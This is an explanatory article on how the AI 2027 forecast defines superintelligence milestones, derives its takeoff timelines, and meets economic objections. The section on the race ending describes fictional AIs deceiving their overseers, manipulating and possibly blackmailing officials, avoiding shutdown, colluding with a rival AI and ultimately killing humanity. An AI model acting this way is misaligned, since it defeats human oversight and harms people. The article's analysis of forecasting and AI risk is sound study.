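# Artificial superintelligence as a milestone in AI 2027

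## What AI 2027 counts as artificial superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means an AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every kind of thinking. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story. In one of its two endings, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an ASI by December 2027. Its five authors published it on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind the scenario. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander turned their material into a narrative. The story starts with the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 and reaches full automation of coding in early 2027. It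 then splits into a "race" ending, where AI takes over, and a "slowdown" ending, which the AI Futures Project's *Our first project* calls utopia "(sort of)". In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely for human-level general AI, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

### The four milestones

A scenario with dates needs milestones that an AI has either reached or not. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, defines four, the last of which is artificial superintelligence (ASI).

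The first is the superhuman coder (SC), which handles the coding in AI research, such as implementing an experiment that somebody else has thought up, as well as the company's best coder. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the best coder needs. The speed requirement applies to finished tasks, so an agent that writes code 30 times faster but wastes most of its attempts doesn't qualify.

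A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher. This takes research taste as well as coding, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The same two factors of 30 apply. SCs and SARs are called superhuman because of their speed and numbers, and neither has to think better than the best human.

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is the first milestone to exceed the human range in quality. It is better than the best human AI researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the company, and still has 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. An ASI, in the April 2025 wording, is better than the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the best and the median professional. This median is for the whole field, whereas the SIAR's is for a single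 elite company. Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe an ASI as roughly an SAR for every cognitive task, which suggests that the speed and number of copies also apply to an ASI, though they don't say so explicitly.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier forecasting model in December 2025, revised these definitions. It changed "every cognitive task" to "virtually all", which is sensible because under the April wording, falling short on a single task could disqualify an AI that outclassed humanity at everything else. It also dropped the factors of 30 from the SAR, which now only has to match the productivity of the project's best researchers within a fixed share of the project's computing power. Finally, it added a test for ASI, in which the AI is placed in the present day with the resources of a large tech company and three months to prepare. The AI qualifies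 if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, and do them at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

Without the "twice the gap" requirement, the definition of ASI describes a lower milestone, the top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The same 95% threshold applies, with the same resources and three-month period. A TED-AI needn't do all those jobs at once, as long as it could take on any 10% of them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. It could therefore put most office workers out of a job and still fall short of ASI by the full "twice the gap" margin.

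The December text also redefines the median professional as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained professionally for the task. The earlier definition used the median of the actual profession. The authors changed it because professions differ in size and in how hard they are to enter. The gap between the median and the best, and therefore the bar for ASI, is small in a field that admits only brilliant people and large in one that takes nearly anyone. These differences have little to do with how hard the work is for an AI, and using a standard population removes the distortion they cause. The change probably also raises the bar for selective professions, because the median SAT-taker, even after training, would be weaker than the median person who got in.

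### Twice the gap, in numbers

If the best researcher at a company is worth 3.25 median researchers, the gap between the best and the median, measured by subtraction, is 2.25 median researchers. The 3.25 figure comes from a small survey of AI researchers and covers only research taste. An AI that exceeds the best researcher by twice that gap is worth 7.75 median researchers, or about 2.4 of the best.

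Kokotajlo and Lifland mean something much bigger. They measure the gap in logarithms, where equal distances stand for equal ratios:

log(AI ÷ best) = 2 × log(best ÷ median), so AI ÷ best = (best ÷ median)²

The square of 3.25 is about 10.6, so the AI is worth more than ten of the best researchers, or 34 median ones. AI 2027 uses logarithms because they better fit the spread of ability among AI researchers. It assumes a lognormal distribution, in which most people cluster near the middle and a few are worth several times as much. It also uses the squared ratio, rounded to 10, to calculate how much an SIAR would speed up research.

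The April definition of the SIAR contains a second rule, however, and it is a different one. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the top researcher's lead over the median and set the AI's own lead over the top researcher at "2 doublings more", and they add in brackets that this makes the difference twice as large in log space. It doesn't, in general. Two doublings are a factor of four, so this rule multiplies the ratio by four where the other one squares it. The same survey gave a ratio of 6.25 for research skill as a whole, coding included, and there the two readings are far apart:

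| Best ÷ median | AI ÷ best if the log gap doubles | AI ÷ best with "2 doublings more" |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 10.6 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6.25 | 39 | 25 |

The two phrasings agree only when the best researcher is worth exactly four median ones. Otherwise, the same sentence sets two different standards for how good an SIAR must be. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that 4 was their own guess before the survey answers came in, which may explain why both phrasings appear. The difference matters little to the forecast, given how uncertain everything else is.

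The December version drops the doublings and measures the gap in standard deviations. It compares the AI with a hypothetical, unlimited population of people from the process that produced the company's researchers, for example by sampling from parallel Earths. It then converts the AI's percentile in that population into a number of standard deviations above the median, as if skill followed a bell curve. An SIAR is three times as far above the median as the top human. If the top researcher is one in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the SIAR is at 9.3. When skill is lognormal, this is equivalent to the squaring rule, because the ratio of the SIAR's skill to the median is the cube of the best researcher's ratio to the median, which makes the ratio of the SIAR's skill to the best researcher's the square of that same ratio.

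### Does the ruler reach that far?

For most kinds of work, nobody has a ratio to square. One can survey people about how much faster AI research would go if everyone were as good as the best colleague, but it is much less clear what it would mean for one judge or novelist to be worth 3.25 others, let alone for an AI to be ahead of the best one by twice that gap. Using standard deviations partly solves this, because percentiles require only a ranking of who is better, not a measure of how much better. But every real human is below the AI, so the ranking would have to include people who don't exist, and no one can look up the AI's percentile among them. The December model doesn't attempt such a ranking. It tracks AI research ability and converts that into general ability by a step described as very rough, so its dates for ASI are dates for a certain level of research skill, combined with a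 guess about the general ability that goes with it.

The definition can be tested on chess, which has a proper scale of skill. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply the odds in a player's favor by ten. A typical grandmaster is rated about 2500 and Magnus Carlsen about 2850. Adding twice that gap to Carlsen's rating gives 3550, which is about where engine rating lists put the strongest programs, though engines and humans mostly play in separate pools. By the April rule, then, chess programs are roughly at the ASI level in chess, which fits the common view that they are far better than any human. The December median gives a different result. If everyone who took the SAT trained as a chess professional, the median player might reach 1800. That number is a guess, but it raises the threshold to 4950, far above any existing engine.

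Perhaps no chess engine could ever reach 4950. Chess is finite, so unbeatable play is possible in principle, but nobody knows whether it would earn that rating. In some other tasks, people already reach the ceiling. Any attentive adult can play perfect tic-tac-toe, and a proofreader who catches every error leaves no room for an AI to be twice as far ahead. Parallel Earths don't help here, since a billion more proofreaders could at best tie.

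"Virtually all" allows for some of these tasks to be exceptions. Others look less capped on a different measure. If the median professional errs in 20% of cases and the best in 5%, accuracy can rise by only five more points, but the error rate has fallen by a factor of four and could fall by another factor of sixteen, to about 0.3%. This works as long as the scale can be chosen task by task. AI 2027 has no published rule for choosing it, and the choice can decide whether an AI passes. The December test reduces the problem in practice by counting jobs, because each job combines many tasks and few jobs consist only of tasks that people already do perfectly.

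The most important doubt for the forecast concerns the range between the best human and the ASI, where there are no data. Thomas Kwa raised it in a summary of the December model on the forum LessWrong. Kwa later wrote *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents a simpler, related model, for METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. In the December model, a researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median's research taste, and taste keeps growing exponentially from there. Kwa extended the curve to nine standard deviations, where it gives research ideas 3.7 cubed, or about 50, times better than the median researcher's, and admitted having no idea whether that was right.

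On a bell curve, about one draw in nine quintillion falls at least nine standard deviations above the mean. If companies each employed a thousand researchers drawn from that distribution, it would take about nine quadrillion companies to expect one such researcher among them.

The modelers replied that their full model includes an upper limit on taste, which Kwa's summary left out, so growth is slower than exponential far from the human range. They also cited a survey of twelve respondents, in which a standard deviation near the top of the human range seemed to improve taste about as much as one across the whole upper half, as an exponential predicts. They told readers to be very skeptical of the survey. Even if its results are accurate, they support the curve only up to the best human, and the ASI is three times as far out.

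In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had argued more loosely that research taste in humans appears to have a long upper tail with no sign of flattening, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the best person now alive marked the limit. They guessed that a thousand Earths, or a million, would contain somebody with about ten times the taste of today's best. The argument for a higher limit is persuasive, but the guess is hard to reconcile with their later curve. A million copies of that thousand-person company would have a top researcher about six standard deviations above the median, and on the December curve that person would be about 3.4 times as good as today's best. The comparison is loose because the April guess concerned whole populations, not companies, but either the true tail is fatter than the December curve or ten was too high.

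Kwa responded by not modeling this region. The model METR published omits research taste beyond the early stages, so it gives dates for the automation of AI research but not for ASI.

### One expert or ten thousand

All these versions compare the AI with an individual, such as the best researcher or the best lawyer. But hard problems are usually solved by groups, so an AI equal to ten copies of the best physicist would not obviously match the field of physics as a whole.

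Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the classic treatment, calls an intellect superintelligent if it greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AI 2027 keeps that breadth, and the December wording even repeats "virtually all", but it puts a number on "greatly" and specifies which human to measure from. Most of the objections above arise from that number. Bostrom's definition is too vague for them to apply, so it doesn't settle the point.

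*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Google DeepMind, instead reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and it should take a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because a group with better tools might first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem.

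Genewein and colleagues also have a scale, at least in theory. The Legg-Hutter score, named after two of the paper's authors, rates an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simple ones. Nobody can compute it exactly, and they don't use it to set a threshold. They use it to show that intelligence can lie on a continuum, and they place ASI far along that continuum without specifying a point. AI 2027 couldn't leave the threshold unspecified, because a forecaster needs a defined milestone to date.

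Whether the April supplement or DeepMind sets the higher bar for ASI depends on what many copies can do together. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, so the fair comparison is between one group and another. In the April supplement, OpenBrain in 2027 can run the equivalent of 50,000 SARs at 30 times human speed. Such a group could do ten years of work in four months, well within the one year that DeepMind's standard allows, and each member is as good as the best human researcher even before the "twice the gap" requirement is applied. An ASI as defined in the April supplement should therefore easily meet DeepMind's standard on a problem that needs only thought. This might not hold more generally, because faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments, and copies share blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland's wild guess is that the lack of diversity would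 multiply the pace of research by between 0.28 and 0.95.

The December definition makes the comparison harder because it drops the factors of 30 and doesn't specify how many jobs an ASI must do at once. An AI could meet it by doing one job at a time and still be outperformed by a large, well-run institute. Genewein and colleagues grant that a system at expert level in every area but no higher, such as a TED-AI, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between human-level AI and what they call ASI. In AI 2027's terms, a TED-AI is still two full gaps short of ASI.

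## The authors' case for superintelligence about a year after a superhuman coder

By Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates, human researchers without AI help would need more than a century to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to an ASI. They expect OpenBrain to do it in about a year, because the AIs at each milestone do the research that leads to the next one. For each step, they estimate the human-only time, which is how long a fixed staff of human researchers would need with a fixed supply of hardware and no training run bigger than the SC's. They also estimate the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier would give the calendar time if the multiplier stayed constant, but it keeps rising during the step.

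| Step | Human-only time (median) | 80% interval | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 1.5 to 10 years, if not zero | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The human-only time grows about fivefold with each step. The starting multiplier grows fivefold and then tenfold, so the last step takes the least calendar time even though it would take humans alone the longest.

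A high multiplier doesn't guarantee an ASI, because it measures how fast research goes relative to human researchers. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that halves every year with human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AIs would run out after 18 to 37 days. Estimates of how long humans alone would take therefore have to allow for improvements getting harder to find.

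### How long humans would need

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases for the step from SC to SAR. They estimate a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR or very close to one, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. There is a 25% chance that the AI only needs new training environments that use no more computing power than the SC's did, and human engineers could build those in about two years. There is a 30% chance that the new environments need much more computing power, so the company has to wait for more efficient algorithms. In the remaining 30%, the obstacle is scientific, for example if research requires an AI that learns from far less data. They allow about five years for each of the last two cases.

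The authors expect years rather than decades because of the history of game-playing AI. They say it took about a decade to progress from AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players, to EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play. It took about six years, so the example supports their case more strongly than they claim.

They extrapolate the later steps, starting from an AI that matches OpenBrain's median researcher. They guess that by the time such an AI exists, the field will have done the equivalent of about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace. They think humans would need another 5 years at that pace to reach an SAR, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. Total research would then grow from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5.

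They assume that every doubling of this stock improves the AI's research skill by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the SIAR is twice as far above the SAR as the SAR is above the median researcher, so the stock has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times. That takes it from 15 to about 34, which is 19 more years. If x is the number of years from the median researcher to the SAR, the general formula is:

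SAR to SIAR = (10 + x) × ((10 + x) ÷ 10)² − (10 + x)

Setting x to 1 gives 2.3 years and setting it to 25 gives 394 years, close to the ends of the published interval. The entire range for this step comes from uncertainty about x.

The authors also use these figures to estimate a parameter, r, which is the number of times research skill doubles when the stock of research doubles once. Going from 10 to 15 is about 0.6 of a doubling, and they credit it with a fivefold improvement, or 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. If x were 10, the stock would double once and r would be 2.3. If r is above 1, progress accelerates once AIs do the research, because each doubling of the stock more than doubles the skill of the AIs that produce the next one. Other researchers' estimates of r are lower. The fivefold improvement is also a loose reading of the survey behind the ratios of 6.25 and 3.25. With 3.25 instead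 of 5, r is 2.9, and 3.25 is the ratio the authors use for their later multipliers.

The formula doesn't contain r, which cancels out as long as it is constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that r should fall, but expect little effect "on short timescales". This is a weak reason to treat r as constant, because r should fall as research accumulates, and the stock of research more than doubles in this step, however few months that takes.

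The step from SIAR to ASI requires one more guess, about how many jumps it equals, where a jump is the distance from SAR to SIAR. They count a bit less than one jump for moving the comparison from a single elite company to the whole field, where the median professional is weaker and the gap to the best is wider. They add about half a jump for extending the AI's skill from AI research to all other cognitive tasks. That makes 1.25, which they raise to 1.5 because they expect r to change. (They write that r will increase, which looks like a slip, since a higher r would make the step shorter.)

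The half jump has to cover law, medicine, diplomacy, novel writing and everything else people do with their minds. AI 2027 argues that many of the skills of an extremely good AI researcher would transfer, especially if its training covered general skills. This is plausible, but AI 2027 offers no data showing that the gap is half a jump rather than three.

One jump multiplies the stock of research by 2.25, so 1.5 jumps multiply it by about 3.4, from 34 years to 114. That is 80 more years with every input at its median, while the authors' simulation, which draws the inputs at random, has a median of 95. The interval reaches a million years because the number of jumps is an exponent. If x were 15 and the last step were 5 jumps long, both within the authors' 80% intervals, humans would need about 1.5 million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the top of their range is probably too high, but they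 find it conceivable that progress would slow dramatically before ASI if hardware never improved.

### Where the multipliers come from

A superhuman coder would speed up coding by a factor of about 100, but the authors give it a multiplier of only 5, because the company still has to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. Most of the gain comes from using computing power better. With coders this fast, a company can devote all its chips to the most promising project for a while, catch bugs before an experiment starts, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Multiplying their guesses for these effects gives 5.8, which they lower to 5.

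The same method gives 417 for the SAR, but they rejected that figure because it "feels too high". They relied instead on two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24.

The estimate of 26 starts with every researcher working 30 times faster, which leaves each of them a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the computing power would slow progress to 60% of its normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Their formula gives 26%, but the difference has little effect on the estimate. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then cut the result by about half because copies lack diversity.

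The estimate of 24 comes from an earlier survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies, who imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of how much this would speed up overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. The authors doubled this, because about half of AI progress comes from computing power and the multiplier covers only software, and then multiplied by the same 2.5. They were surprised that the two methods agreed so well, though the agreement is a little less impressive because both methods use the 2.5 factor.

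That factor comes from their own survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best employee rather than its median employee. Eight people answered, and their median answer was the 6.25 mentioned above, with 3.25 for research taste alone. Because real companies already employ some of their best people, the authors counted only half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, taking the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

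For the SIAR, the authors used 3.25 because they expected taste to be the scarce skill once coding took almost no effort. Squaring 3.25 and rounding to 10 raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. Using 6.25 would have raised it to almost 1,000. For the ASI, 1.25 jumps of a factor of 10 would multiply it by another 18, but they cut this to 8 because r should be falling by then, which gives a total of 2,000. All this requires that AI can far exceed human ability, and the authors guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at choosing experiments.

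Eight answers from the forecasters' friends are weak evidence for multipliers in the hundreds and thousands. The simulation treats the multipliers as exact, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among its limitations. So the published intervals, though wide, reflect only the uncertainty about human-only time. Another limitation is that the simulation leaves out growth in computing power, which would speed up progress.

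They also asked four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to estimate the first two steps. The forecasters' combined medians were 0.55 years from SC to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR, compared with the authors' 0.3 years for each. The three who estimated the second step expected it to last longer than the authors did, even though they thought it would take less human work, 11.5 years rather than 19. Their figures imply an average multiplier of roughly 12 during that step, while the authors' imply about 64.

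### The last step in calendar time

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a simulation for the calendar times and printed no formula, but one can be reconstructed from their note that the multiplier rises exponentially between milestones. If a step takes H human-only years while the multiplier goes from m₁ to m₂:

calendar time = (H ÷ m₁) × (1 − m₁ ÷ m₂) ÷ ln(m₂ ÷ m₁)

For the last step, H is 95, m₁ is 250 and m₂ is 2,000. If the multiplier stayed at 250, the step would take 95 ÷ 250 = 0.38 years. Because the multiplier rises, the step takes 0.38 × 0.875 ÷ 2.08 = 0.16 years, or 58 days, which matches the published figure. The reconstruction also gives the published 0.3 years for the step from SAR to SIAR. It gives 0.4 years for the step from SC to SAR, and the 15% chance that this step takes no time lowers the median to about 0.3 years.

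The authors' upper estimate of 56 years from SAR to SIAR is probably a misprint, because 380 human-only years come to about 6 calendar years and their own date range for the SIAR ends in 2034.

At this pace, the AIs do a year's worth of human research every 15 hours on average. The half-jump from AI research to all other cognitive tasks takes 12 days if it comes at the end of the step and 20 days if it comes at the beginning.

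The time from SAR to ASI depends heavily on a guess about how long humans alone would need to get from the median researcher to the SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider 10 years instead of 5. The next step then takes 60 human-only years and the last one 560. With the same multipliers, each of these steps takes about 11 months, so the time from SAR to ASI rises from under six months to almost two years. That would still be very fast by ordinary standards, but slower than the scenario in AI 2027.

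### The scenario's date and the authors' own

The December 2027 date comes from the race ending, where OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a superintelligent AI researcher in November and artificial superintelligence in December. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down its most advanced AI, which has been deceiving it, and goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence then arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

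By coincidence, April 2028 is also the median date for ASI in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which assumes that OpenBrain gets its SC in March 2027 and that training compute doesn't grow. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the simulation gives at least a 10% chance of no ASI this century. Kokotajlo and colleagues are less cautious in the scenario itself, where they call it plausible that the AI progress of 2027 could go "up to ~5x slower or faster". At the slow end, one year would become about five.

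The medians for the three steps add up to about nine months, which would put ASI in December 2027, as in the race ending. The median for the whole period is longer because each step can overrun by much more than it can finish early. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead say the difference arose because they kept adjusting the forecast after fixing the story's dates, which they considered nearly as plausible as their medians.

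This argument assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027. A separate supplement, the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, estimates that date. The authors' expectations were later than the story's. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been 2027 since late 2022 and moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published. Lifland's medians in April 2025 were 2030 for the SC and 2031 for AGI. The project treats AGI as equivalent to TED-AI, which is a lower bar than ASI, so both forecasters' medians for ASI were presumably later.

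In *Introducing AI 2027*, posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten on launch day, Scott Alexander acknowledged that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events would move more slowly in about four out of five cases. In the original foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues claimed only that superintelligence by the end of the decade was "strikingly plausible".

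A forecast can have 2027 as its most likely year and 2028 or 2031 as its median. In April 2025, less than two years remained before 2027, but AGI could arrive any number of years after it, and these later possibilities make the median later than the most likely year. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other papers had compared the old most likely year with newer medians, which made the forecasts seem to have changed more than they had.

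### What the ASI does in the story

The ASI in the race ending is Agent-5. Its predecessor, Agent-4, doesn't share OpenBrain's goals. Agent-4 works out how its own neural network functions, uses this to design a much more efficient successor, and gives that successor the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. In November 2027 OpenBrain starts running 400,000 copies of Agent-5. Each copy is far enough above human experts at AI research to meet the definition of an SIAR, and it can quickly teach itself other subjects. AI 2027's table of milestones dates ASI to December, but in the narrative Kokotajlo and colleagues don't mark the moment when Agent-5 becomes an ASI, and they don't describe it as far beyond human geniuses in every field until mid-2028.

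Agent-5 spends its first weeks on office politics, making sure the committee overseeing OpenBrain sees reassuring evidence and nothing alarming. By December it is advising cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress, many of whom talk to it for hours a day. It trades favors among them and may blackmail an official when it is certain it won't get caught. It could attempt a coup, but people might still switch it off, so it prefers to become indispensable. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so quite a lot of the story doesn't depend on the AI meeting their definition of ASI.

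The later chapters of AI 2027 depend more on superintelligence. In 2028 Agent-5 runs new industrial zones that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. It secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2029 the two countries replace both AIs with a joint successor that serves the AIs' interests. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

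Safer-4, the ASI in the slowdown ending, has similar abilities and, as far as its makers can tell, the goals they intended. It also bargains in secret with the Chinese AI but reports the conversation to the White House. The resulting treaty averts a war, and by 2029 many diseases have cures and poverty is disappearing. A small committee of executives and officials still controls the AIs.

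## The case against so fast a rise, and the authors' replies

### Do more researchers help without more chips?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against a software intelligence explosion in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published shortly before AI 2027 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Their case rests on AI researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas. They argue that ideas and experiments are probably complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other. If so, a company with a million brilliant AI researchers would speed up only until it ran short of chips, and would then have to wait for factories to make more. They note that, among the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times a year.

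How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but below 1, progress has a maximum speed no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. They say a value that low would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

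Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, worked out maximum speeds in a reply, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). If labor and computing power start with equal weight and σ is the elasticity, the standard economic formula gives:

maximum speed-up = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

At 0.7, research could never go more than about five times as fast as it does now, whereas AI 2027 has an SAR multiplying the pace by 25 and an ASI by 2,000. The authors' medians for the two steps from SAR to ASI add up to 114 years of human research. Dividing 114 by the maximum speed-up gives the shortest time those steps could take without more chips:

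| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up | Shortest time from SAR to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 57 years |
| 0.7 | 5 | 23 years |
| 0.83 | 32 | 3.6 years |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 | 6 weeks |

AI 2027 allows less than six months, which requires an elasticity of at least 0.89. The estimates Davidson cites from the rest of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, all below that minimum.

Davidson doesn't think those estimates apply to AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by only a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over time, businesses reorganize to use plentiful labor, which pushes the elasticity toward 1, and fast-thinking AIs might do this in weeks. Davidson's own range for the elasticity is 0.83 to 1. That range is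 compatible with AI 2027's timetable but doesn't make it likely, and he gives only a 10 to 40% chance that efficiency could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

A commenter on Davidson's post found a deeper problem with the formula. In a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks slowly, the formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could speed up research only about fourfold. Today's companies already do research far more than four times as fast as that one researcher could. The maximum speedup therefore depends on which input is scarce at the start, and Erdil and Barnett's borrowed number doesn't settle that.

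Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly, using data on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company can easily replace people with chips, it should buy many more chips per employee when chips get cheaper. By this test, the elasticity was 2.58, high enough for an intelligence explosion.

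They then counted experiments on the scale of the company's largest training runs instead of raw computing power. Those runs have grown so much that each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages. This measure gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

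Neither estimate is solid. There were only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so the second result is especially doubtful. Davidson had also argued that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, and yet progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed supply of chips, because some algorithms, such as the transformer behind today's language models, help much more at large scale.

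The question was still open in September 2026, when *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) called the evidence on computing power mixed. Its 20-odd authors include Davidson and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They think the answer depends on whether experiments on small models can show researchers what works in huge ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company could run short of chips for training new models.

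Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that computing power matters, and they already reduce their multiplier for an SAR because of it. They cite an informal Twitter poll of 185 people, in which the median respondent expected ten times as much computing power to speed up their research by only 1.2 to 2 times. But they suspect that researchers at leading AI companies depend more on computing power than these respondents do. They also point to the very high pay of top researchers. But even if talent and chips were complements, an extra genius would be worth a lot to a company with plenty of chips and few geniuses, so the high pay is weak evidence of what the fifty-thousandth genius would be worth.

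### Tasks that AI can't speed up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If collecting data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't shorten it, research can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this assumes the AIs would do the same work as humans, only faster. If they chose experiments that taught them twice as much, progress would double even if every experiment took as long as before. They also expect synthetic data to replace much of the data people now provide.

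The reply is correct, but it makes the forecast depend even more on research taste. If a tenth of the work is stuck at human speed, a multiplier of 2,000 requires experiments 200 times as valuable as the ones people choose. The authors allow for this only by guessing how far taste can improve.

Training is harder to avoid. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, while AI 2027's median forecast for the step from SIAR to ASI is 58 days. The AIs would have to keep improving an already trained model or find a much quicker way to train a new one. Chan and colleagues think both are possible but don't know how far either could go.

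### Do good ideas run out too quickly?

Even with unlimited chips, research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Whether AI progress speeds up anyway depends on r, the number of doublings in research skill per doubling of research. Suppose r is 2. Doubling the stock makes the AIs four times as productive, and the next doubling needs twice as much work, so it takes half as long. In general:

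time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1 − r)

When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. Kokotajlo and Lifland's r of about 4 means each doubling takes about an eighth as long as the one before. With Davidson's 2022 estimate of 2, each takes half as long, and with his later estimate of 1.2, 87% as long.

Epoch AI researchers Erdil and Barnett are more doubtful. They thought an explosion was about as likely as not if only research effort mattered, and unlikely once they accounted for experiments. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary of their view, r is probably near or below 1, and if it starts higher, it will fall below 1 before efficiency has improved tenfold.

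In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% interval was entirely above 1 only for language models. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. When they used OpenAI's staff and computing budget instead, their figures implied an r of about 0.96.

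These numbers treat research effort as a single input. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes to computing power, so if only the number of researchers grows, r should fall to roughly a third of its value. This brings all their estimates, and Davidson's, below 1. AI 2027's r of 4 stays above 1, at about 1.3, but it drops to 0.8 if humans would need ten years rather than five to get from the median researcher to an SAR. The reduction assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is exactly 1. If it is lower, a fixed supply of chips would limit progress even more.

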